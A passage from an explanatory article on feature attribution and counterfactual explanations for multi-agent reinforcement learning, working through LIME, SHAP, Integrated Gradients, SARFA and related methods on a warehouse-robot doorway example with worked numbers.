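# Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations for decisions made over time by several agents

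## What does it mean to explain one decision of an agent that acts among others?

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to the people who work with them. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, acts and affects what happens next, such as a game player, a traffic-light controller or a robot. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train one. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them, without anyone labelling the right action at each step. The result is usually a neural network, and people cannot tell from its weights why it took a particular action.

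Researchers built the best-known explanation tools for models that make one prediction at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. An agent's decision is harder to explain because it is one of a series in which each decision shapes the next, and because other agents may be deciding at the same time.

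A warehouse robot carrying a shelf reaches a doorway and waits for one step while a second robot approaches from the other side. A supervisor could ask which of the first robot's inputs mattered: the other robot's position, the other robot's heading, or its own load. The supervisor could also ask which earlier step brought the robot to this doorway, and whether it waited because of the approaching robot or because of a third one that had blocked the other route. Other questions are what the robot would have had to observe to drive on, and what would have happened if it had done so. These questions call for different computations, and a correct answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

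### The vocabulary, applied to the robots

The example is close to a standard test environment, the Multi-Robot Warehouse. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version in which each robot can turn left, turn right, drive forward, or load and unload a shelf. An empty robot can pass beneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors. Delivering a requested shelf earns a reward of 1. According to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), when two robots try to enter the same cell, the simulator lets one move and blocks the other. With a doorway and an action for waiting added, the supervisor's puzzle can arise in this environment.

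The *state* is the complete situation: where every robot and shelf is, and which shelves are on request. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent receives, here by default a square of 3 × 3 cells centred on the robot. This gap is called *partial observability*. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that some papers also call observations or histories "state". The distinction matters for explanations because an attribution method can only give credit to something that the robot's network received.

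A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its actions, say 0.7 for waiting at the doorway and 0.2 for driving forward. Under partial observability, an agent usually does better if it remembers what it has observed. Amato therefore defines a policy over the whole history of an agent's observations and actions, and notes that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. So the robot may be waiting because the second robot crossed its 3 × 3 square two steps ago, even though the second robot has since left the square. An explanation that scores only the current observation would miss this reason.

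The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually discounted so that a reward arriving $k$ steps later counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the delivery is ten steps away. Driving on is worth 0.904 if the way is clear. Waiting one step lowers that to 0.895, while a jam that adds five steps lowers it to 0.860. With these invented numbers, waiting is better if the chance of a jam exceeds about one in five. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a fixed policy, and its action-value form gives the expected return of taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards. One way to estimate either is to average the returns of *rollouts*, which are simulated continuations of the episode from a chosen state.

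With several robots, what happens next depends on the *joint action*, the set of actions that all agents take at one step. The standard model is the *Markov game*, where several agents share an environment, each with its own actions and rewards. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) uses the version with partial observability, where each agent's policy should maximise that agent's expected return given the policies of the others. So if the second robot is retrained to always give way, waiting at the doorway becomes less valuable for the first robot, even though the first robot's network has not changed.

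In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the most common approach according to Amato, training may use information that no single robot will have later. Many such methods train a critic, a network that estimates values. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic may evaluate $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the value to agent $i$ of a full state and all agents' actions, while the deployed policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ depends only on agent $i$'s own observation. The critic is not used once the robots are at work. An explanation computed from it can help to judge whether waiting was a good idea, but it cannot establish what the robot based its choice on, because the critic's input included aisles that the robot could not observe.

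### One decision or the whole policy

A *local* explanation concerns one decision or episode, such as "it waited because the other robot was one cell from the door", while a *global* explanation concerns the agent's behaviour in general, such as "loaded robots give way to empty ones". Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the literature up to 2024 by what each work explains and counted 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Saulières suspects this reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where the only things to explain are single decisions and the whole model. Explanations of sequences are the relevant ones for the supervisor whenever the cause of a decision lies a few steps back.

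The line between explaining a decision and explaining a policy is blurry. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced answers to three types of question about a group of agents: when they do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. As *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) observes, the answers describe likely paths rather than one particular run, though the questions can sound as if they are about particular decisions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extended the questions to agents that each act on a local view. Its method collects many episodes, works out which tasks came before which, and marks the order as uncertain where the episodes don't establish it. A typical answer is that task A must be complete before agents 2 and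 4 can finish task C, and that task B *may* have to be. This helps someone plan the day's work but doesn't explain why a particular robot stopped at a particular door.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Some policies are interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree whose branches a person can follow from observation to action. *Post-hoc* methods take a trained policy as it is and explain it afterwards. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for post-hoc methods because interpretable designs scale badly to complex tasks and many agents. This is a position paper's argument, not a measured result, but there is some evidence that interpretable designs can sacrifice performance. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*,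 describe a decision tree that imitated a network playing a Mario game but failed to match its performance. Deeper trees scored better but were harder to read. Post-hoc methods have a different drawback, which is that a separate explainer can disagree with the network it explains, while a tree that is itself the policy cannot have this problem.

### What the explainer needs access to

Post-hoc methods differ in how much access to the agent they need. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs for altered copies of one input. It needs only *black-box* access, which means feeding in an observation and reading off the probability of waiting. SHAP is a family of methods that divide an output among the inputs using a rule from game theory, and its sampling forms also need only black-box access. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) classes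 two of these, Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP, as model-agnostic, meaning that they work on any model whatever its internals. Other members of the family, such as Deep SHAP, use the structure of a particular type of model.

Integrated Gradients adds up the network's derivatives along a path from a reference input, the *baseline*, to the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) stress in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the method requires no change to the network, only some calls to the gradient operation. It works for any policy that is a differentiable network, but it is not strictly model-agnostic because it needs the network's gradient. It can't be applied to a decision tree, and customers can't use it if the robot's manufacturer lets them query the policy but withholds the network.

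Querying a policy shows only what the robot would do if it received a different observation. Finding out what would happen afterwards requires a simulator or some other model of the environment, including the other robots.

### Four things that can receive credit

Attribution methods assign credit, and it matters a great deal who or what receives it. The familiar recipient is an *input feature*. Saulières found 13 works that explain single actions with SHAP and three that use LIME. Even with these methods, one must decide what counts as a feature before computing anything. The warehouse observation encodes each of its nine cells as seven numbers, so a feature could be one of those numbers, a whole cell, or everything that describes the second robot.

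An explanation can also assign credit to a *time step*. Saulières describes EDGE, which predicts the final reward of an episode and marks the steps that mattered most for it, such as the moments in a lost game of Pong that were important for the defeat. In the warehouse, the important moment might be six steps before the doorway, when the robot turned into the narrow corridor.

A time step includes more than the robot's own *action*, since the other robots also moved and new requests may have come in. Marking that step therefore does not show that the robot's turn was responsible. To assign credit or blame to the turn itself, one has to compare it with another action the robot could have taken in the same situation.

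Finally, credit can go to an *agent*. Poupart and colleagues treat this as a known problem of multi-agent systems and point to the Shapley value, a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join, though they note that it can take a lot of computation. Such scores usually divide the team's performance, whereas the supervisor asked why the first robot waited. The second robot may be the whole reason for that wait even if it delivers nothing all day.

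Adding up the scores of the features that describe an agent gives only part of that agent's share in a decision. For the second robot, the sum includes the effect of its being observed where it is, but not the effect of what it did earlier and out of view, such as carrying off the shelf that the first robot would otherwise have fetched by another route.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always announce which one they intend.

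In research on classifiers, a counterfactual is a changed *input* that flips the output. Gajcin and Dusparic give the usual example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change for the application to succeed. The explanation should change as little of the input as possible. For an agent, the equivalent is a *counterfactual state*, an altered observation in which the agent would choose a different action. For example, the first robot would have driven through the doorway if the second had been facing away from it. Saulières found five works of this kind.

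The other meaning involves changing an *action* in a recorded episode. The result is a *counterfactual outcome*, what would have happened had the action been different. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for whole alternative sequences of actions. According to the summary in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the alternative may differ from the recorded sequence in at most $k$ actions and must lead to a better result. Computing such an outcome requires assumptions about how the environment works and how random events would have turned out. Researchers usually write these assumptions as a structural causal model, a set of equations with noise terms.

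A counterfactual state describes the robot's policy, whereas a counterfactual outcome depends on the whole warehouse, including the other agents. Both can be correct and still lead to different conclusions about a decision. Suppose the robot would have driven on if the other agent had faced away, but driving on would have done no harm in the actual situation either. Then the robot was sensitive to the other agent's heading and also too cautious.

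### Why the older methods do not carry over unchanged

A single decision is hard to explain partly because an agent's choices affect its later inputs. Gajcin and Dusparic note that supervised learning treats its examples as independent, whereas an agent reaches a state only because of earlier states and actions. In their example, an agent in a grid moves right because it picked up a blue key some time ago and is now heading for the blue lock. Scores for each feature of the current state explain the move in terms of that state alone and omit the earlier step of picking up the key.

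The same dependence makes it unclear which altered inputs are fair to use. A loan model comes with a data set of applicants from which an explainer can draw altered inputs. A trained agent has no natural equivalent, as Gajcin and Dusparic also point out, because the observations it meets are the ones its own policy leads it to. Changing the numbers in a warehouse observation one at a time can easily produce a robot that carries one shelf while standing beneath another. The network will still return action probabilities for that observation, but it is doubtful that they reveal anything about the wait at the doorway.

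Changing one agent's decision can change how the other agents respond. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. If a different suggestion would have led to a better outcome, the suggested treatment may have been better for the patient, or it may only have prompted the clinician to override it. The improvement in the outcome looks the same in both cases, so it is not enough to judge the AI system by.

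A follow-up by the same group, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), analyses a simulated episode in which treatment failed. It estimates that treatment would have succeeded with 82% likelihood if the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation. It attributes 45.6% of the override's effect to the later decisions that the clinician and the AI system would have made in response, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. These figures depend on assumptions about the simulator's causal structure.

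In the doorway example, the question "what if the robot had driven on?" is incomplete until it specifies how the second robot behaves. If the second robot repeats its recorded moves, the two meet in the doorway and jam. If its policy can react to the changed situation, it may stop short, and then the shelf arrives a step early.

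## How do LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score the inputs of a single choice?

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each explain a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns one number. To apply them to a policy, one picks one observation and one output, such as the probability of driving forward. The methods then score only the entries of that observation, just as they would score the inputs to a loan model.

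Suppose the network of the doorway robot has only two inputs. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the doorway is empty and 0 if the other robot is standing in it. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the other robot faces away and 0 if it faces the first robot. The probability of driving on is

$$P(\text{go}) = 0.1 + 0.4\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_1x_2.$$

This probability is 0.1 when the doorway is blocked, whichever way the other robot faces. When the doorway is empty, it is 0.5 if the other robot faces the first one and 0.9 if the other robot faces away. The robot has just driven on with both inputs at 1, and the supervisor wants to know why. The probability is 0.8 higher than at a baseline of (0, 0). Half of this rise comes from the empty doorway alone. The other half arises only when both inputs are 1, and it is unclear which input should get the credit.

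### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to describe the input in terms of parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent. For a photograph these might be patches of the image, and for the robot they could be whole cells or the two facts above. LIME then makes altered copies of the input by switching random parts off, feeds each copy to the model and records the output. It gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

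$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the model to explain, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of it are present. $D$ measures distance from the original $x$, and the width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weights fall off with distance. $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations; in practice, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of parts that may appear. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took them under three seconds on a laptop.

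The doorway example has only four possible copies, so there is no need to sample. Let each switched-off input halve the weight, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.2. The observation (1, 1) then has weight 1, the two copies with one input off have weight 1/2, and (0, 0) has weight 1/4. The best-fitting line is

$$P(\text{go})\approx -0.08+0.67\,x_1+0.27\,x_2.$$

The two scores add up to 0.93, although the probability rose by only 0.8. LIME's coefficients are slopes of a line that fits well near the observation, and they don't have to add up to the change in probability. The line predicts 0.86 at (1, 1), close to the true 0.9, but a negative probability at (0, 0).

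The scores also depend on $\sigma$, which the user chooses. They become 0.76 and 0.36 if each switched-off input divides a copy's weight by ten, and 0.6 and 0.2 if all four copies count equally. With more inputs, LIME has to draw a random sample of copies, so running it twice on the same decision can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output.

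Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the observation, no linear explanation will be faithful, though we can measure how badly it fits the samples. They add that the chosen parts may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, switching image patches on and off can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Likewise, if the robot's parts were just "cell occupied" and "cell empty", the explanation could not include the other robot's heading.

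### SHAP

SHAP divides the total among the inputs using the Shapley value. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this value with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can. Each party's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

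The calculation needs a characteristic function $v$, which gives a value to every subset $S$ of the players. The Shapley value of player $i$ among $n$ players is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the amount player $i$ adds by joining $S$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For a policy, the players are the inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

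For now, let an unknown input take its baseline value of 0. If the doorway is added first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the heading then raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. If the heading is added first, it changes nothing, and the doorway then raises the probability by the full 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives the doorway 0.6 and the heading 0.2, so each gets half of the 0.4 increase that requires both inputs.

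Four axioms justify this rule, the Shapley value, because it is the only rule that satisfies all of them. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing, as 0.6 and 0.2 do here. *Symmetry* gives equal scores to players who add the same amount to every subset. *Nullity* gives zero to a player who never adds anything. *Linearity* requires the scores for a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of the two games' scores. Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Sharing the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but gives a share to a player who never adds anything.

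Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties of their own. *Local accuracy* is close to efficiency, and *missingness* gives no credit to a part that was already absent. *Consistency* requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both, as in the doorway scores that summed to 0.93.

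The trouble with the formula is the number of subsets. The warehouse observation consists of 63 numbers, which have about nine quintillion subsets. Treating each of the nine cells as one feature reduces this to 512. For cases in between, Lundberg and Lee devised Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model in the manner of LIME but gives a copy with $k$ of $M$ parts present the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

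This weight is highest for copies that keep very few or nearly all of the parts, so it has little to do with closeness to the original. With nine cells, a copy that keeps one cell weighs as much as a copy that keeps eight (0.111), while a copy that keeps four weighs only 0.003. The weight is infinite when all parts or no parts are present, so the line must pass through both end points. In the doorway example, it must start at 0.1 and end at 0.9. The line that does this and best fits the two remaining copies has slopes of 0.6 and 0.2.

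### Integrated Gradients

If the policy is a differentiable network, we can measure how steeply the output rises with each input. At (1, 1), the slopes are 0.8 for the doorway and 0.4 for the heading. But a slope at one point can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

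Integrated Gradients avoids this by following the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and collecting the slopes along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are enough.

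On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$. The slope for the doorway is $0.4+0.4\alpha$, which averages 0.6. The slope for the heading is $0.4\alpha$, which averages 0.2. These scores sum to 0.8, the change in output. The sum always matches this change, a property called *completeness*, which also helps check the arithmetic. If the computed sum differs from the change, the calculation used too few points on the line.

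Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree here because both divide a product of two inputs equally when each goes from 0 to 1. They don't agree in general. In an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change of 1 in the output. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were recommending their own method, acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

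The straight line used by Integrated Gradients passes through fractional values, which never occur for a robot that observes the world in ones and zeros. Halfway along the line, the doorway is half empty and the other robot half faces away. The formula for $P(\text{go})$ happens to behave sensibly at such points, but a real network would not have been trained on them. The Shapley calculation avoids fractional values, but it also uses unrealistic inputs because it mixes entries of the observation with entries of the baseline.

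The scores depend on the baseline. Compared with a blocked doorway and a robot that faces away, (0, 1), the doorway gets 0.8 and the heading gets 0, since the heading is the same in both situations. Compared with (1, 0), the heading gets 0.4 and the doorway gets 0. Both pairs of scores are correct, because each explains why the robot went in the actual situation when it probably would not have gone in that baseline situation.

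Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. A policy has no such neutral baseline, because its action probabilities always sum to one and a baseline that makes driving unlikely makes some other action likely. If the robot can only drive or wait, it waits with a probability of 0.9 at the baseline (0, 0). An all-zero warehouse observation would have a similar problem, since zeros can mean an empty floor.

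### Filling in missing inputs

SHAP usually averages the model's output over values the missing inputs might have had, instead of using a single baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this step undermines the claim that SHAP's answer is unique. The theorem singles out one rule for dividing a given game's total among the inputs, but it doesn't determine which game to use, and people have built several for the same model and input.

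Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as a *conditional* average, which is the output averaged over the situations in which the known inputs occur together. This is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a *marginal* average, which draws the missing inputs from their usual distribution regardless of the known ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two averages agree only when the inputs are independent.

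In the warehouse, the two inputs may be strongly dependent. Suppose the other robot either blocks the doorway and faces the first robot, or has left the doorway and faces away, and that both happen equally often. Then only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. With no inputs known, the average probability of driving is 0.5, so the difference to explain is now 0.4 instead of 0.8.

| Stand-in for missing inputs | Neither known | Only doorway known | Only heading known | Both known | Doorway's score | Heading's score |
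|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the conditional version, an empty doorway implies that the other robot faces away, and vice versa. Either fact alone predicts a probability of 0.9, so each gets a score of 0.2. These scores measure how informative each input is about the robot's choice.

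In the marginal version, knowing only that the doorway is empty leaves the heading open, so the average output is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. Knowing only the heading leaves the doorway open, and the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, the same as when neither input is known. The resulting scores, 0.3 for the doorway and 0.1 for the heading, measure how the network responds when someone changes one input and leaves the other alone. The scores also depend on how the missing inputs are drawn when neither is known. The 0.5 average comes from drawing them together, as they really occur. Drawing each one separately lowers it to 0.4 and changes the scores to 0.35 and 0.15.

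Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is right because a program's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe are related. To measure one input's effect, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they were. Their simplest example uses the same two situations as the doorway case, but with a function that returns $x_1$. At (1, 1), the conditional version gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25, although the function never uses $x_2$.

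The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the ten, yet the conditional version gave all seven non-zero scores. A regulator who had forbidden the use of a feature could mistake such a score for proof of a violation.

They also found that conditional scores fail to distinguish between inputs when values rarely repeat. If no other recorded case shares any value with the one being explained, any single input identifies that case, so all inputs get the same score. A robot that measures speeds and angles to several decimals has this problem. Pooling similar cases helps, but then the scores depend on how similar the cases have to be. More generally, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional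 distribution is typically unknown, so one has to estimate it for every subset.

*shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues for the conditional version because marginal averaging tests the model on implausible combinations of inputs that never came up in training, such as the robot carrying one shelf while standing beneath another. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which cites Frye and colleagues (2021) for the conditional version, adds that marginal scores give too much weight to a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of the data.

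A second policy, $P(\text{go})=0.1+0.8\,x_2$, uses only the heading. It behaves exactly like the original policy in the two situations that occur, so it has the same conditional scores, 0.2 and 0.2. Its marginal scores are 0 and 0.4, which correctly show that it ignores the doorway. But the two policies differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Training did not correct the outputs for those inputs, and a dishonest developer could alter them to make the marginal scores misleading.

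Marginal scores suit a supervisor who wants to know which numbers the network uses, although they rest on behaviour nobody will ever observe. Conditional scores are better for someone who wants to predict what the robot will do from partial information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also finds drawbacks in both, since conditional methods require an additional model of how the features are related and marginal methods run the original model on inputs outside its training data.

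*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another method, which accounts for how the features affect each other in the real world. Suppose the other robot clears the doorway by turning away. Setting the heading to "away" then also empties the doorway and raises the probability to 0.9, but setting the doorway to "empty" leaves the heading as uncertain as before. The scores are 0.1 for the doorway and 0.3 for the heading, the reverse of the marginal scores. They reflect the warehouse more than the network, and computing them requires knowing the causal direction in advance.

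### Which output to score

A policy network returns one number per action, but the methods explain a single number, which can be obtained in several ways. Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability of a class. Sarpong and Commey use the *logit*, the raw score that the network computes before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For an agent that learned action values, the obvious candidate is the value of an action, called its Q-value.

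The choice of scale can change how important an input looks. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so an input that raises the log-odds of driving from 4 to 8 looks important on the log-odds scale but increases the probability by less than 0.02. In the doorway example, scoring the logarithm of the probability against the baseline (0, 0) gives Shapley values of 1.90 for the doorway and 0.29 for the heading. The doorway then counts more than six times as much as the heading, up from three times.

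A different weakness of logits and Q-values is that an input can raise all of them at once. Suppose the robot also observes that its delivery point is near, which raises the Q-value of driving from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of waiting from 0.45 to 0.85. If we explain only the Q-value of driving, the short distance gets a score of 0.4, even though it did not make driving more attractive than waiting. Scoring the difference between the two Q-values solves this, since the difference is 0.05 either way. Shapley values are linear, so subtracting one action's scores from the other's gives the scores for the difference. However, this method requires choosing an alternative to compare against, and "why drive rather than wait?" may have a different answer from "why drive rather than turn left?".

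Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often do not make clear whether they explain what the agent does, what it expects to happen or what actually happens. Explaining a Q-value explains what the agent expects. Explaining the actual return is harder because it also depends on the agent's later decisions.

### SARFA: keeping only what is specific to the chosen action

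Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method to handle inputs that affect every action. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the value of nearly every move, so a method that compares Q-values before and after the removal will highlight it. A method that compares the entire list of action probabilities will highlight a black pawn on c6, because removing the pawn makes a different move better while leaving the bishop's move as good as before.

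Their method, SARFA, removes one feature at a time, which turns the state $s$ into $s'$. It then applies softmax to the Q-values to get a share $P(s,\hat a)$ for the chosen action $\hat a$ and computes two quantities:

- *Specificity* is the drop in that share, $\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$. Removing the white queen hurts all moves alike, so $\Delta p$ stays small.
- *Relevance* is $K=1/(1+D_{KL})$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how much the removal reshuffles the shares of the *other* actions among themselves. It is 1 if they keep their proportions and approaches 0 if they change completely.

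The score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, $S=2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, which is low whenever either is low. If a removal lowers the chosen action's share by 0.4 and leaves the other actions' shares in the same proportions, the score is 0.57. If the drop is still 0.4 but those proportions change enough to give a $D_{KL}$ of 1, the score is 0.44.

SARFA can count the same effect in more than one input's score, so its scores are not shares of a total. If the doorway robot can only drive or wait, there is one other action and $K$ is always 1. If we treat $P(\text{go})$ as the softmax probability, switching off the doorway scores 0.89 and switching off the heading scores 0.57. Switching off either input removes the 0.4 that needs both, so both scores include it. The softmax also makes the scores depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten wouldn't change which action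 has the highest Q-value, but it would change every $\Delta p$.

To find out whether the maps help people, the authors gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from SARFA or one of two older methods. The results were:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
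| Greydanus and colleagues (2018), changes in state value and policy | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues (2018), change in the Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA maps than with no map, but much worse with the older maps, so a poorly focused explanation may be worse than none. The table gives no margins of error, and the text around it doesn't always match. The text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, but players who had them solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map. The paper's claim of a 25% gain in accuracy and a 31% reduction in time over existing methods also doesn't follow from these numbers.

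Three stronger players, rated above 2200, also marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their majority opinion with an AUC of 0.92, which means that a marked piece got a higher score than an unmarked one in about 92% of comparisons. Removing a random irrelevant piece from each position didn't change the AUC. Both experiments measure whether SARFA finds the pieces that matter to a human solving the puzzle. In puzzles with a single correct move, those are probably also the pieces that matter to Stockfish's choice, but the experiments don't test this directly.

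Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores each feature in isolation, can produce impossible positions, and can't assign importance to an empty square because it only removes things. The last limitation would be serious in the doorway example, where the robot drove on mainly because the doorway was empty.

### A current application: ReShap

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply SHAP to agents with more than two actions, which an earlier framework, SILVER, could not handle. They trained agents with three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on the video games MsPacman, with nine actions, and RoadRunner, with 18, and on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with four engine commands. For the video games, a neural network first condensed the screen into 16 numbers. They recorded the states each agent visited (from 1,000 episodes in MsPacman) and computed SHAP scores for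 every state. They used the conditional SHAP formula, averaging over the states that the agent's own policy reaches.

The scores are easiest to read for LunarLander, whose eight inputs are physical quantities. Vertical speed had the largest average influence on all three agents. Altitude came second for two of them, and horizontal position came second for the agent trained with A2C. In the video games, the scores refer to 16 unnamed numbers, so a supervisor learns little from knowing that number 13 was important. The paper lists this among its limitations. The video games do provide a good sanity check on SHAP, because the A2C agents took the same action in every recorded state of both games and their SHAP scores were all close to zero, as they should be for a policy that ignores its inputs.

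The output to explain is harder to choose when there are many actions. The paper's formula for a deterministic policy averages the numbers that code the actions. With two actions coded as −1 and 1, a positive score means that the input favoured the action coded 1. But with nine numbered actions, the average of actions 2 and 8 is action 5, which is a different move. The scores are then meaningful only if they refer to the probability of one particular action, as they do in the paper's formula for stochastic policies.

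The same problem appeared in a second part of the project, which used simple models to imitate each agent. One was a linear regression that predicts the action's number and rounds it. When it imitated the PPO agent on LunarLander, it crashed, and its return was −258.1% of the agent's. A decision tree reached 81.8% of the agent's return, and a logistic regression, which scores each action separately, reached 99.1%. In MsPacman, the decision trees matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents almost exactly.

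These returns aren't evidence for the SHAP scores, because Qian and colleagues trained the imitators only on the recorded states and actions. Their study doesn't test the scores either, since its 50 participants had to work out what a decision tree would do in four MsPacman states.

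## What changes when the choice is one step in a sequence?

The scores described so far can show that an empty doorway made the robot more likely to drive on, but not what happened after it did. That is enough for a loan model, which only makes a prediction. An agent acts to obtain a return, and an input can strongly influence its choice without affecting that return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced a framework called SVERL based on this difference. A 2025 extension by Beechey and colleagues computes Shapley values for the agent's actions, the return it obtains and the return someone would predict.

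### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. When only the features in a subset $C$ are known, SVERL averages the policy over all the states that share their values:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

Here $s_C$ is the known values, and $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends in state $s'$ when it observes those values. These fractions come from the *steady-state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs while the policy runs. The formula fills in the unknown values using the conditional method from ordinary SHAP, with the agent's own experience in place of a data set.

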